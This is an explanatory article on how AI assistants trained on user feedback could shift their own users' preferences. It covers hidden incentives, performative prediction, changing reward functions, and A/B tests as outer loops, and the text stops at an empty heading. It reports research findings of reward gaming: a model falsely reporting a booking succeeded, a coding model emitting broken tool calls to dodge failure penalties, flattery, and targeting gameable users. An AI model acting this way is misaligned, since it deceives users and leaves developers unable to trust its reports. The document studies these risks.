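# How serious self-induced distributional shift is for AI assistants trained at scale

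## What self-induced distributional shift is and how an assistant could cause it

Self-induced distributional shift is a change in a machine-learning system's input data that the system's own behaviour causes. The "distribution" is the mix of inputs the system receives: who uses it, what they ask for, and how they react to its output. That mix also changes for many reasons unrelated to the system. For example, the inputs to a crash-prediction program trained on summer data will shift when it starts to snow. AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, however, could cause a shift themselves. A conversation can change what a person believes, wants or expects, and developers may train the next version of the assistant on what that person later writes and clicks.

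*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) gave the idea its name ("auto-induced" and "self-induced" mean the same thing). Its main example is a news recommender whose designers judge it by how accurately it predicts readers' clicks. Accuracy can rise because the recommender gets better at predicting its existing readers, or because the readers become easier to predict, either because their interests narrow or because the unpredictable ones stop visiting. The designers wanted only better prediction, but the accuracy figure is the same either way. Much of machine-learning theory excludes this problem by assuming that each data point is drawn independently from one fixed distribution that the system cannot alter.

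Statisticians distinguish two ways the data can shift. If x is the input (a person and their request) and y is the person's response, covariate shift is a change in P(x), that is, in who uses the system or what they ask. For example, if an assistant drafts routine emails well, people may start bringing it delicate letters that they used to write themselves. Concept shift is a change in P(y|x), which means the same person responds differently to the same thing. A novelist who has had months of warm praise from an assistant might give a thumbs-down to a frank critique that she would have welcomed in the first week. Krueger and colleagues cite experimental evidence of a similar effect with news, in which Pennycook, Cannon and Rand found that a single exposure to a false story made people more likely to believe it.

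Self-induced distributional shift isn't bad in itself. A collision-warning system that works will change its own data by preventing the crashes it predicts, as its makers intended. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, make the same point about tutoring programs and therapy chatbots, where influencing the user may be the main purpose of the product. They also show that the same mathematical description can fit both manipulation and welcome change. Judging whether a shift is harmful therefore requires considering the system's purpose and what its users would endorse, not just the size of the shift.

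### Incentives that training can and cannot find

Krueger and colleagues use "incentive" to describe how a system is scored, without implying that the system has a motive. An incentive for a behaviour is *present* to the extent that the behaviour would raise the system's performance score, and otherwise *absent*. It is *revealed* if training, given enough capacity and experience, would produce the behaviour more often than chance, and otherwise *hidden*. The system *pursues* the incentive if it actually behaves that way.

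If some readers are harder to predict than others, the recommender has an incentive to drive them away. When training is myopic, meaning that it credits each recommendation only with the click or non-click that immediately follows, this incentive stays hidden because training never connects today's recommendation with next month's readership. An outer loop, a slower process that compares several recommenders by their results over time and copies the best, can reveal the incentive because those results reflect changes in readership. This happened in the toy experiments of the 2020 paper. Even then, the system may not pursue the incentive, because working out which articles repel which readers may be too hard, or simply predicting clicks accurately may produce better results.

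If an engineer sees no sign that a system is driving users away, they can't conclude that the incentive to do so is hidden, because training may not have found the behaviour yet. An incentive that is hidden under one training procedure can also appear under another, even if the performance measure stays the same.

Hiding an incentive is also weaker than forbidding the behaviour, because a system with no incentive to change people's preferences may still change them by accident. Krueger and colleagues think such a system is often preferable to one with an incentive to *preserve* preferences, since people should be free to change their minds in response to good arguments.

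### How developers train an assistant

Developers build an assistant in stages. In pretraining, a large neural network learns to predict text in an enormous collection of writing. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the next stages for ChatGPT's models at the time. In supervised fine-tuning, the company trained the network on ideal responses "written by humans or existing models". It then ran reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to prompts, reward signals score them, and training updates the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

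Some scores come from a reward model, a second network that developers train on human comparisons of answers to predict how highly a person would rate a new one. Others come from tasks with checkable results, such as code that either passes its tests or doesn't. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues), an account from the code-editor company Cursor, describes simulated coding environments as the primary way to train coding models. Developers also generate training data from written principles. Human feedback still plays a central role, according to *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of Claude conversations by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere.

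Scores can also come from ordinary users' feedback, such as a thumbs-up, a choice between two answers, or an edit that the user keeps. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) says developers find this feedback attractive because it costs them nothing, tracks the satisfaction and engagement they earn money from, and could help fit answers to each person. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026) adds that users may be more representative than trained annotators. The source of the score matters a great deal for self-induced shift, because an assistant may persuade a user to score it higher, whereas persuasion has no effect on a test suite.

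Timing matters as well. Data are on-policy when the version of the model in training is the version that produced them. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain why this requires contact with users. Cursor's Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit. In a simplified version of its reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and silence scores zero. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

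0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

so it pays to show a suggestion only when p exceeds 25%. The algorithm raises the average reward, J(θ) = E[R(s,a)], where θ stands for the model's weights, s for the state of the user's code, drawn from a distribution P(s), and a for the suggestion. Its estimate of which way to move the weights is valid only for suggestions from the current model. After each update, then, Cursor has to put the new model in front of users and collect fresh reactions, a cycle that took 1.5 to 2 hours in 2025. Repeated short cycles of this kind are online training.

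The same formula illustrates a hidden incentive. It treats P(s) as fixed, but if the suggestions gradually change how people write code, P also depends on the weights. The true slope of the average reward then has another term, which the update omits. There may be an incentive to shift the data, but this rule reinforces each suggestion based only on whether that suggestion was accepted.

Developers also run A/B tests, which randomly assign users to two versions and compare the results. OpenAI says that its tests look at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. Such a test can pick up changes in users that a single rating misses, but the results can be odd. *When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) shows this with an invented example. Two models each serve 100 people who want a routine email, and each writes a usable draft 90% of the time. The better model's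 drafts are excellent in 80% of cases, and the weaker model's in 10%. People who get an excellent draft return with a difficult request, those who get a merely usable one return with another routine request, and the rest give up. The better model succeeds on 70% of difficult requests and the weaker one on 30%.

| | Better model | Weaker model |
|---|---|---|
| Success in first round | 90% | 90% |
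| Second-round requests: routine / difficult | 10 / 80 | 80 / 10 |
| Success in second round | 72.2% | 83.3% |
| Average of both rounds | 81.1% | 86.65% |

The better model is at least as good on every type of request, but it loses the A/B test because people trusted it with harder work. A benchmark with a fixed set of prompts would rank the two correctly if it included some difficult ones. Li concludes that a model can raise its score by steering people towards easy requests, for instance by offering simple follow-up tasks. This result is theoretical and no field data support it, but the arithmetic assumes only that users adapt.

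### How a change in users gets back into training

The most direct route is feedback. People whose standards have changed rate answers by their new standards, and a reward model that developers fit to those ratings will reproduce them. Frequent retraining keeps the reward model up to date with what people currently want, but Carroll and colleagues argue that it may fail as a safeguard for that reason, because people whose preferences the system has already changed will express the new ones, and retraining will then lock them in.

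An assistant can also change its user data by driving some people away, even if nobody's mind changes. In Li's example, the people who receive unusable drafts stop asking, so later data come only from those who stayed. Krueger and colleagues describe a media outlet whose inflammatory articles attract readers with extreme views and alienate moderates, which may look like an improvement in a recommender's metrics. In real data, it is hard to tell whether users have changed their minds or the mix of users has changed. Sharma and colleagues studied feedback that Claude users submitted between late 2024 and late 2025 for what they call disempowerment potential, the risk that a conversation distorts a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Moderate or severe cases became more common over the period. It is unclear from the data whether the cause was a different mix of people sending feedback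 (covariate shift), growing trust in AI among the same people (closer to concept shift), or something else, such as a new model.

An assistant can also shift later training data through the text it writes. When OpenAI fine-tunes on responses from existing models, one model's habits can pass directly to its successor. Conversation logs include the assistant's responses too, and researchers are working on ways to learn from these logs. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026), for example, starts from records of a user's task, the assistant's answer and the user's next message. People also publish what assistants write for them, and later pretraining datasets may include it. All of this counts as self-induced shift under the definition, but it can happen without changing any person, so a new model's resemblance to an old one is not by itself evidence that users have changed.

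### What a serious problem requires

The full worry about assistants is serious only if four conditions all hold. The assistant must change people, and that change must reach the training data. Training, or the developer's choice among candidate models, must reward the change, and the result must be large and harmful.

Each link can fail separately. People change all the time, so showing that an assistant changed them requires a comparison with how they would have developed without it, which is how Carroll and colleagues define influence. Developers who train on old data, or on ratings from paid annotators, keep much of the change out of the training data, although annotators may use assistants too. If updates credit each answer only with its own rating, they can fail to reward the assistant for changing people. Choosing which model to launch based on weeks of usage figures might still reward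 it for doing so, because that choice is an outer loop run by human managers.

Even a rare problem can affect many conversations when an assistant has hundreds of millions of users. Sharma and colleagues found severe potential for distorted beliefs in fewer than one in a thousand Claude conversations, and they cite more than 800 million weekly users for ChatGPT. If ChatGPT's rate were as high as one in a thousand and each user had only one conversation a week, there would be about 800,000 such conversations weekly. However, this estimate counts potential harm, and nobody has shown that training on these conversations made the next model worse.

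Discussions of this subject often conflate three things that break the chain at different points. The most common is immediate gaming, where an answer wins approval by exploiting traits the person already has or something the person can't see. In one simulation by Williams and colleagues, a booking tool fails out of the user's sight, and the model learns to report success because mentioning an error tends to bring negative feedback. Cursor's Composer, a coding model, learned to emit broken tool calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because the company was discarding those examples and the model therefore avoided the penalty for failing. Neither trick required users to change. On the evidence so far, OpenAI's overly flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025 is also immediate gaming.

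Unrewarded drift is a change in people that an assistant causes but that does not raise its score in training. For example, people may pick up the assistant's turns of phrase or check its answers less often. This drift can be harmful and as widespread as the product, but training does not select for models that are better at causing it.

In rewarded shift, training favours a behaviour *because* it changes people. Carroll and colleagues imagine Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for junk food. An assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction would earn more reward by soothing her worries about her health than by holding her to the plan. Alice would end up truly satisfied, but when she made the request she might have been appalled at that outcome.

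We can distinguish gaming from self-induced distributional shift by imagining that a stranger replaces the user after each answer. The false report of a booking would still get a thumbs-up, so it is gaming. Soothing Alice would no longer lead to better ratings later, because the system would not serve her again after making her easier to please.

The boundary between gaming feedback and changing the people who give it blurs over repeated rounds of training. Flattery may win approval today and also accustom people to flattery, so that the next round of feedback favours it more strongly. This loop can grow even though no update rewards the model for changing people. It seems the more likely danger for an assistant with short-sighted training, because it needs neither an outer training loop nor credit for long-term effects.

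### The two opposing cases

The case for little concern starts with how most models are trained. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain wrote in September 2025 that most other providers used static datasets or paid labellers and gave users a new model only every few months. This description comes from a competitor and is a year old, but if it still holds, users influence the weights slowly and in few ways. Much of the reward for coding comes from simulated environments, which have no users to influence. User feedback is also a noisy training signal. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) reports that training on feedback from real conversations improved results on MTBench, a benchmark for chat models, but not on a harder benchmark. A reward for changing people would have to be detectable despite that noise, and it would arrive long after the answer that earned it. On this view, assistants will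 change their users much as other popular technologies have, but training will not select for those changes.

The reason for alarm is that these protections are mostly side effects of how developers happen to work. Krueger and colleagues call hiding incentives through offline training potentially brittle, because a developer who doesn't know what is holding an incentive back can remove the restraint without noticing. Online training removes some of that restraint, and Jackson and colleagues say that Cursor can ship a new version of Composer as often as every five hours. The signal also doesn't have to come from most users. In simulations by Williams and colleagues, models learned to single out gameable users (people who can be led by harmful means to give positive feedback) even when they made up only 2% of the population, and behaved well with everyone else. In real approval data, Sharma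 and colleagues found that conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received thumbs-up at rates above the baseline. Both findings, however, concern approval of the current conversation. To conclude that shift is rewarded, one must also assume that such conversations change people lastingly and that some part of the developer's process then benefits from those changes.

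## When training rewards a system for changing its users

If each update credits an answer only with its own rating, training seems unable to reward an assistant for changing its users. Krueger and colleagues used a game small enough to check by hand to test when training still rewards such changes.

### A game against one's own last move

A single agent plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its past self. At each step it cooperates or defects, and its reward depends on that move and its previous one, which it can't observe.

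| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last step | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated last step | 1/2 | 0 |

In either row, cooperating earns 1/2 less than defecting, but it also puts the agent in the bottom row at the next step, where both rewards are 1 higher. Always cooperating therefore averages 0 per step, and always defecting averages −1/2. The row represents the state of the users, so an agent that cooperates gets less reward now but leaves the users in a state that gives it more reward at the next step.

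In this test, Krueger and colleagues set the discount factor (the weight that training gives to later rewards) to zero. A learner that maximises only its present reward should defect, so frequent cooperation counts as failure. It means that training has revealed to the learner the incentive to cause distributional shift.

With plain REINFORCE, a standard algorithm that makes an action more likely when a high reward follows it, the agents almost never cooperated. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and ranks them after a fixed number of steps, called the interval. It replaces the worst 20% with copies of learners from the best 20% and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. The rewards and the discount factor stayed the same, but many agents now learned to cooperate. This required short intervals and large populations, out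 of a tested range of 10 to 1,000 learners. A large population is more likely to contain an unusually cooperative learner, and short intervals give the procedure more chances to copy it.

One reason is that the ranking reflects longer-term effects than the updates do. Krueger and colleagues ranked learners by their reward on the last step of the interval, when a cooperative learner is already benefiting from its earlier moves. However, cooperation also appeared when the interval was a single step. Their explanation is that a learner that cooperates now probably cooperated on the previous step too, so it tends to be in the better row when learners are ranked.

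In the paper's example, five agents all cooperate until one switches to defecting. The defector earns 1/2 while the others earn 0, so the procedure copies it over another agent. At the next step, the copy also earns 1/2 because the agent it replaced had cooperated, but the original defector earns −1/2 because of its own previous defection. One step later, both defectors earn −1/2 and the rest still earn 0, so by the rules of the table the procedure then replaces the defectors with cooperators. After the initial switch, defecting benefits only an agent that has just replaced a cooperator.

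Two control experiments separated these explanations. When the researchers replaced population-based training with a second REINFORCE loop that maximised the total reward over the interval, cooperation appeared only for intervals longer than one step, as the time-horizon explanation predicts. The other control used Q-learning with no outer loop. Q-learning keeps a running average of the reward for each action and usually picks the action with the higher average; here the agent chose at random 10% of the time. The agent records rewards for defection mainly in the top row, near −1/2, while it is mostly defecting, and rewards for cooperation mainly in the bottom row, near 0, while it is mostly cooperating. The two averages can therefore end up almost equal, and in 10 of 30 runs the agent kept cooperating most of the time.

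The Q-learning result appeared only when the researchers gave the agent an artificial memory of a bad outcome from defecting and fixed its starting row. Otherwise, the agent always learned to defect. The result is evidence that a zero discount factor doesn't guarantee myopic behaviour, but not that ordinary training often fails in this way.

A prediction version of the test gave similar results. A program guesses two random numbers that average zero, so its best guess for each is zero. But if it guesses above 0.5 for the first number, the second varies less next time. Ordinary training kept the guesses near zero, while population-based training raised the guess for the first number, which made the current error larger but later errors smaller.

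### Context swapping and the simulated news recommender

Krueger and colleagues also tried a remedy called context swapping, which trains N learners in N copies of the environment and moves every learner to a different copy at each step. If N is larger than the number of steps between rankings, no learner returns to a copy before the next ranking. A learner that cooperates then gets a lower reward itself and leaves the better row to a competitor. This training procedure is similar to replacing the user with a stranger after each answer.

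In both tests, swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level of plain training, and every Q-learning run passed. The main exception was a population of 10 with an interval of one step, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

Next, the researchers built a simulated news service with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step, a user arrives and the recommender, a small neural network, chooses the top article. Seeing an article always increases that user type's interest in its topic, which is concept shift. It also makes users of that type more likely to visit in future if they like the topic and less likely if they don't, which is covariate shift. The researchers trained 20 learners, either separately or with an outer loop that replaced the least accurate with copies of the most accurate every 10 steps. They ran 20 trials, using the same random seeds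 with and without the outer loop.

With the outer loop, accuracy improved faster. The readership also drifted faster, and its interests drifted both faster and further. In a typical run, only one type of user was left after a few hundred steps.

The researchers also compared shift at equal levels of accuracy, because an accurate recommender shows people more of what they already like, and this alone could explain the faster drift. Learners with the outer loop caused more shift than the others above 60% accuracy, but less below it. The extra shift therefore isn't just a by-product of accuracy. A learner also seems to need to be fairly good at its task before an outer loop can exploit the incentive, which would be a reason not to be too reassured by the behaviour of weak models.

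The researchers built the drift into the simulation, so it isn't a finding. They measured the difference that the outer loop makes, and their results held only when they set the user types to start out roughly equal in number and the readership to change faster than individual interests. For an assistant, individual interests could easily change faster than the user base.

Context swapping did not work in the recommender. It had no significant effect on the shift when the outer loop was running, and without the outer loop it mainly slowed learning. Krueger and colleagues attribute this to differences that develop between the copies. All 20 start with the same readers, but each recommender changes its readers, so the best recommendations for one group may be wrong for the next. In the game, though, every copy had the same rules and the same best move. People who have used different assistants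 for months are more like the recommender's readers, so the recommender result is probably the better guide to what swapping would do in practice.

### Drift that nobody rewards

Users can also change a great deal without any reward for changing them. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, study predictions that affect what they predict. For example, a bank that thinks an applicant may default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. They write D(θ) for the distribution of data that appears once a model with parameters θ is in use, and ℓ(Z; θ) for the model's loss, or error, on a data point Z. The model's *performative risk* is its average loss on the data it brings about:

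PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ).

A *performatively optimal* model has the lowest possible performative risk:

θ_PO = arg min_θ E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ).

A *performatively stable* model is the best one for the data that it has itself produced, so retraining on those data returns the same model:

θ_PS = arg min_θ E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ_PS).

The formulas differ only in the distribution they use. We let the data change with each candidate when we search for the optimal model, but hold the data fixed when we check for stability, which means checking whether another model would fit the same data better.

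Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin. A feature X is either +1 or −1, the model predicts heads with probability 1/2 + θX, and the true probability is 1/2 + μX + εθX, where ε measures how strongly the prediction influences the coin. With squared error, the stable model is θ = μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal one is θ = μ/(1 − 2ε). Take μ = 0.1 and ε = 0.3. When X is +1, the stable model predicts heads 64.3% of the time, which is exactly right. The optimal model is overconfident, predicting 75% when heads comes up only 67.5% of the time. Its average squared error is still lower (0.225 against 0.230), because its predictions push the coin further from 50:50, which makes the coin easier to predict.

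That difference in error is an incentive to shift in the sense used by Krueger and colleagues. Retraining on the latest data doesn't find it. Perdomo and colleagues call this procedure repeated risk minimisation:

θ_{t+1} = arg min_θ E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ_t).

Each round of training fits a new model to the data the previous model produced, without accounting for how the new model will change the data. If the process converges, it converges to a stable point.

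*Performative Prediction* (2020) proves that repeated retraining will settle on a stable model if ε < γ/β. Here ε limits how far the data can move for a given change in the model, γ is the minimum curvature of the loss, and β limits how quickly the slope of the loss changes as the model or the data change. Each round of retraining then reduces the distance to the stable point to at most εβ/γ times its previous value. If people respond more strongly than this, retraining may never settle. In one of the paper's examples, the outcome is 1 whenever the prediction is below 1/2 and 0 otherwise, so the retrained model alternates between 1 and 0 forever. The theorem requires the loss to be a bowl-shaped function of the model's weights, which it isn't for large neural networks. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) treats the data as depending on the model's predictions instead of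 its weights.

Here is a simple example of unrewarded drift. Suppose θ is the amount of praise in an assistant's answers, and users' average taste for praise is 1 + 0.5θ. Without the assistant, they would prefer a level of 1, and each unit of praise they receive raises their taste by half a unit. In every round, the developer measures taste and sets θ to match. Starting from 0, θ goes to 1, then 1.5, then 1.75, and approaches 2, where taste equals θ (1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2). Users end up wanting twice as much praise as they did at the start.

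No step in this process rewards the assistant for changing anyone. There isn't even an incentive to shift users' tastes if those tastes vary equally around the average at every level, because users with a taste of 2 are then no easier to satisfy than users with a taste of 1. *The Limitations of Model Retraining in the Face of Performativity* (2024) finds the same thing in a simple regression problem, where retraining reaches the optimal model if the model moves only the average of the data, but falls short if it also changes the spread. If more praise also made people's tastes more alike, pushing praise past the stable level would make users easier to satisfy, and a procedure that compared long-run results could find that gain.

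A stable point is not necessarily good, either for users or by the developer's own measure. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which methods that look for stable points converge on a model that *maximises* performative risk. In the praise example, the developer would find that the assistant matches its users' taste almost perfectly, but could not tell from the error that their taste had changed.

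### How far the drift can go

How far people drift depends mostly on the feedback strength, which was 0.5 in the example. At 0.9, taste would end up at 10 instead of 2, and at 1 or above, taste would grow without limit.

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, studies this kind of process and is more optimistic about strong feedback. He assumes that part of the outcome doesn't depend on the model, such as the quality of a video, and calls this part a stable signal. Here the stable signal is the original taste of 1. Hardt shows that a penalty δ on large values changes the update to (1 + bθ)/(1 + δ), where b is the feedback strength, and that this converges whenever b is positive and less than 1 + δ. With b = 1.5 and no penalty, θ goes to 1, 2.5, then 4.75, and keeps growing without limit. With δ = 1, it goes to 0.5, then 0.875, and levels off at 2. In Hardt's example, clicks on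 a platform depend 90% on the display ranking and only 10% on the quality of the item, but retraining still ends up ranking items by quality.

This guarantee covers the order of the alternatives, not their size, and it assumes that feedback is equally strong for all of them. Hardt also analyses cases where feedback strength varies, and the final ranking can then differ from the original. As an invented example, suppose that frank answers have an appeal of 1.5 that doesn't change with exposure, while flattering answers have an appeal of 1 and a feedback strength of 0.5. If predicted appeal starts at zero, flattery draws level in the second round of retraining and is ahead from the third. The initial preference for frankness was a stable signal, but the order reversed because exposure made flattery more appealing and had no such effect on frankness. It seems likely that some features of an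 assistant's answers are more habit-forming than others.

Developers can also slow the drift by keeping old data. Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024), in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, show that using data from earlier rounds makes retraining converge in more cases, and in their experiments it also converged faster. *Strategic Usage in a Multi-Learner Setting* (2024) finds a similar benefit when people choose among several competing services. The system can oscillate forever if each service retrains only on its current users, but it settles if the updates include a memory of the past.

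For text, keeping old data can have the opposite effect. Hardt considers a language model that trains each round on 10% fresh human text and 90% text from its predecessor. Its difference from human writing shrinks by a tenth each round, so about a third is left after ten rounds. If the developer also keeps all the earlier machine-written text, halving the difference eventually takes about a thousand times as many rounds as have already been run, because the old output dilutes the new human text.

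In both cases the fresh text has to come from people whose writing the model hasn't influenced. If they have picked up its habits, each new batch of their text brings some of those habits back into training and is no longer a stable signal. Ratings have the same problem if the model has influenced the raters. Hardt's result is therefore most reassuring about qualities that people can check against something outside the conversation, such as whether a program runs, and less reassuring about tone or how much people want an assistant to agree with them.

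### When the users' standards are the measure

In performative prediction, the developer uses a fixed measure of error. An assistant may instead be scored by its user, whose judgement can also change. Carroll and colleagues model this by extending the Markov decision process, the usual mathematical description of reinforcement learning. In the standard version, an agent's actions move it between states, and one fixed function assigns the rewards. In their *dynamic reward* version, actions can also change the user's "cognitive state", which includes preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how they evaluate an outcome. Each cognitive state has its own reward function.

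In their example, Bob has an assistant that can expose him to conspiracy theories. Bob doesn't want this, so the first exposure gets a reward of −100. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who values each further exposure at +100. If training adds up the rewards Bob gives at each step, the running total is −100 after one step, 0 after two and +100 after three, so exposing him yields a net reward from the third step on.

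Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version for a simple class of problems in which the person can change only once and can't change back. If the best long-run average reward is higher after the change than without it, then training with a long enough horizon will always favour causing it. So it may seem safest to keep the horizon short, and Krueger and colleagues do recommend myopic training. Other researchers had found cases where a short horizon made things worse. Carroll and colleagues reconcile these results by pointing out that the length of the horizon matters in three ways:

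- Some kinds of influence take many steps, so training with a shorter horizon can't discover them.
- Influence can have an early cost, as with Bob, and a short horizon may end before it pays off.
- Influence can also have a late cost, which a short horizon hides. Clickbait gets a click now and loses the reader's trust later, and Carroll and colleagues say that avoiding it was one reason why YouTube explored longer horizons.

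A developer can't avoid every incentive to influence people just by adjusting the horizon, because shortening it to prevent the Bob problem can bring back the clickbait problem. Carroll and colleagues therefore compare eight possible training objectives for cases where people's judgements change.

| Objective | What training maximises | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Each moment, as the person judges it then | It can pay to change the person early |
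| Final reward | Everything, as the person judges it at the end | Earlier objections don't count |
| Initial reward | Everything, as the person would have judged it at the start | It can lock in old preferences |
| Natural shifts reward | Everything, as the person would have judged it had they developed without the system | It rules out helping people to improve on that path, and some bad influence can remain |
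| Constrained real-time reward | Real-time reward, but only if the person develops as they would have without the system | Often only doing nothing is allowed |
| Myopic reward | The immediate reward | Influence that works at once still pays, and the system is less capable |
| Privileged reward | Everything, by one standard chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose the standard |
| ParetoUD | Outcomes at least as good as doing nothing, by the standards of every state the person could reach | Often only doing nothing is allowed |

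Judging everything by people's initial wishes can still go wrong. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, although he would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that follows his initial wishes pushes him into poetry and keeps him there even after he has changed his mind.

Carroll and colleagues compare the usual way of training assistants on human ratings with both the final-reward and the myopic objectives. A rater compares answers after reading them, so the answers can affect the rater's frame of mind before the rating, but each rating covers only a short exchange. Immediate gaming is possible because an answer can earn a better rating by flattering the rater or hiding information.

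The analysis clarifies the options, but it doesn't show how often real assistants face a choice like the one with Bob. The rewards in the examples are invented, and the theorem depends on the assumptions that a person can be made permanently more satisfied and that training can find a way to do it. The incentive to change users may not exist if people soon return to their old standards, or if more dependent users don't give higher ratings.

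### Retraining failures when both sides want the same thing

Retraining can leave people worse off even when they and the system have the same interests. Banihashem, Collina and colleagues study a stylised model of this in *Failure Modes in AI Retraining Dynamics*. In the model, users adapt their behaviour to the AI, their prompts reveal only part of what they want, and the developer retrains "greedily", meaning that each new version does whatever looks best on the data so far, without trying alternatives to learn about them.

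They find two kinds of failure. In every version of their model, there is a positive probability that the system settles on a poor outcome because nobody explored enough to find a better one. In some versions, the system can also end up strictly worse than it was before any retraining.

As an example of the first failure, suppose an early version of an assistant summarises contracts badly, so people stop giving it contracts and use it only for emails. The developer retrains it on the emails, and the next version is better at those and no better at contracts. The users and the developer are each responding reasonably to what the other does, but everyone would prefer an assistant that could do both. The developer can't see the demand for contract summaries in the data because users have stopped asking for them.

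This self-induced shift happens without gaming and without any reward for shift. The theorem shows only that it happens with positive probability, which could be small, and it doesn't cover a developer that hires experts to test contracts, since that developer is no longer retraining greedily. Even so, the result means that making sure training never rewards an assistant for changing its users would not fix this problem, though deliberately collecting data on unpopular tasks might.

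### Could A/B tests act as an outer loop?

Most of an assistant's training resembles the plain learners in the experiments by Krueger and colleagues more than the population. In pretraining on human writing, the text already exists, so the model's predictions can't change it. *How LLMs are and are not myopic*, an online forum post, calls such training consequence-blind, but notes that this is only partly true once the text includes the output of language models. Later updates can track changes in people's tastes, but they don't credit an answer for the ratings that the same person gives next month.

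A long A/B test might reward an assistant for changing its users, though this is an inference from the toy experiments, none of which involved an assistant or a real product. Suppose a company assigns each user to one of four variants for two months, launches the variant with the most users still active at the end, and builds the next four from it. By the second month, each variant is serving people it has already influenced. If one has made its users more dependent on it or easier to please, its retention will be higher as a result, and the company will be more likely to launch it, even if nobody intends to reward that influence.

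Because people stay in fixed groups, each variant continues to serve the users it has changed, just as each agent in the game faced the consequences of its own last move. If a variant got new users every day, it would gain nothing from having changed the previous ones.

The comparison with population-based training also shows why the effect may be weak. Krueger and colleagues chose that method partly because its outer loop has unusually strong control, copying the learners' weights as well as their settings many times in one training run. A company that builds each model on the weights of the last winner also copies weights. If the company instead starts from a newly pretrained model and keeps only the training recipe, whatever the old model had learned about changing users is mostly lost, although a recipe that tends to produce such behaviour would carry over.

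Our imaginary company also makes fewer comparisons. The simulated recommender had 20 learners and a new round of copying every 10 steps, so it went through dozens of rounds in the time it took the readership to collapse to one type. The company makes six choices a year among four variants. It has neither the large population nor the short intervals that cooperation required in the game.

Noise is a weaker objection for the largest assistants. Suppose 60% of users are still active after two months. With 10,000 people per variant, the difference between two retention rates has a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points, which would hide most effects. With a million people per variant, the standard error is about 0.07 points. A company with hundreds of millions of users can run tests of that size, so it could detect, and select for, small changes in its users.

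A bigger obstacle is that variants differ in many other ways. Suppose that differences in ordinary qualities such as speed and accuracy make retention vary between variants with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, and that lasting changes in users make it vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. If both effects are normally distributed, choosing the best of four variants raises each one, on average, by 1.03 times its variance divided by the standard deviation of the total. Each choice therefore adds about 1 point of retention from ordinary qualities and 0.01 from changing users. After six choices, changing users would have added about 0.06 points, even if every new set of variants differed as much as the first.

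These figures are invented, and the result is sensitive to them. If lasting changes in users mattered as much to retention as ordinary quality does, each choice would raise both parts by about 0.7 points. A company that selected only for usefulness might also get some dependence, because an assistant that people can rely on is more useful and probably makes them more dependent. The outer loop looks possible but slow, and slower than the drift in the praise example, which covered most of the distance in only three rounds without any selection.

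In a long test with fixed groups, harmful changes that drive people away will count against a variant, as clickbait did over a longer horizon. Selection by retention is more likely to favour harms that people don't notice or don't mind, such as a growing need for reassurance. A company could break the link between how a variant changes users and its measured retention by assigning users to a random variant in every conversation, a form of context swapping. But it could then no longer tell which variant was making people leave.

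## Whether averaging over millions of users prevents targeting

A/B tests compare large groups of users, but another worry is that an assistant will learn what works on one particular person and use it on them. The size of the user base seems to rule this out, because all users share one set of weights and each supplies only a tiny part of the feedback. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) lists this dilution among the reasons people regard training on user feedback as low-risk.

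### The dilution argument

A Chinese news report, IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026), lists OpenAI's published figures for ChatGPT: 100 million weekly users in November 2023 and 1.2 billion by autumn 2026. Suppose that all N users contribute equally to training, and that g₁ is the change in the weights that the first user's feedback would produce alone, g₂ the second user's, and so on. The update is their average:

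Δθ = (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_N) / N.

If an assistant has 1.2 billion users, each one supplies less than a billionth of the training update. If scores of +1 and −1 are about equally common, chance variation in the average score over N users (its standard error) is about 1/√N, or 0.00003, which is some 35,000 times one person's share. Suppose a user, Nadia, gives a thumbs-up whenever the assistant calls her poems brilliant. If other people dislike empty praise, their feedback outweighs hers, and the next model should treat her poems as it treats everyone else's.

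Real feedback is less even than this. There is little public data on who rates assistants' answers, but usage varies a lot even within a narrow group. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, gave the same chatbot for two weeks to 38 American students, who each sent between 14 and 277 queries. Ratings are probably more concentrated than queries, since many people never rate anything. Suppose that 1% of ChatGPT's users send ratings and that the most active 1% of those people supply half of them. Each of these 120,000 people would then supply about 1/240,000 of the feedback, which is 5,000 times an equal share but still very little. The concentration would have a larger effect on whose tastes the average represents, because half of the feedback would come from 0.01% of users.

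### Behaviour that depends on a cue

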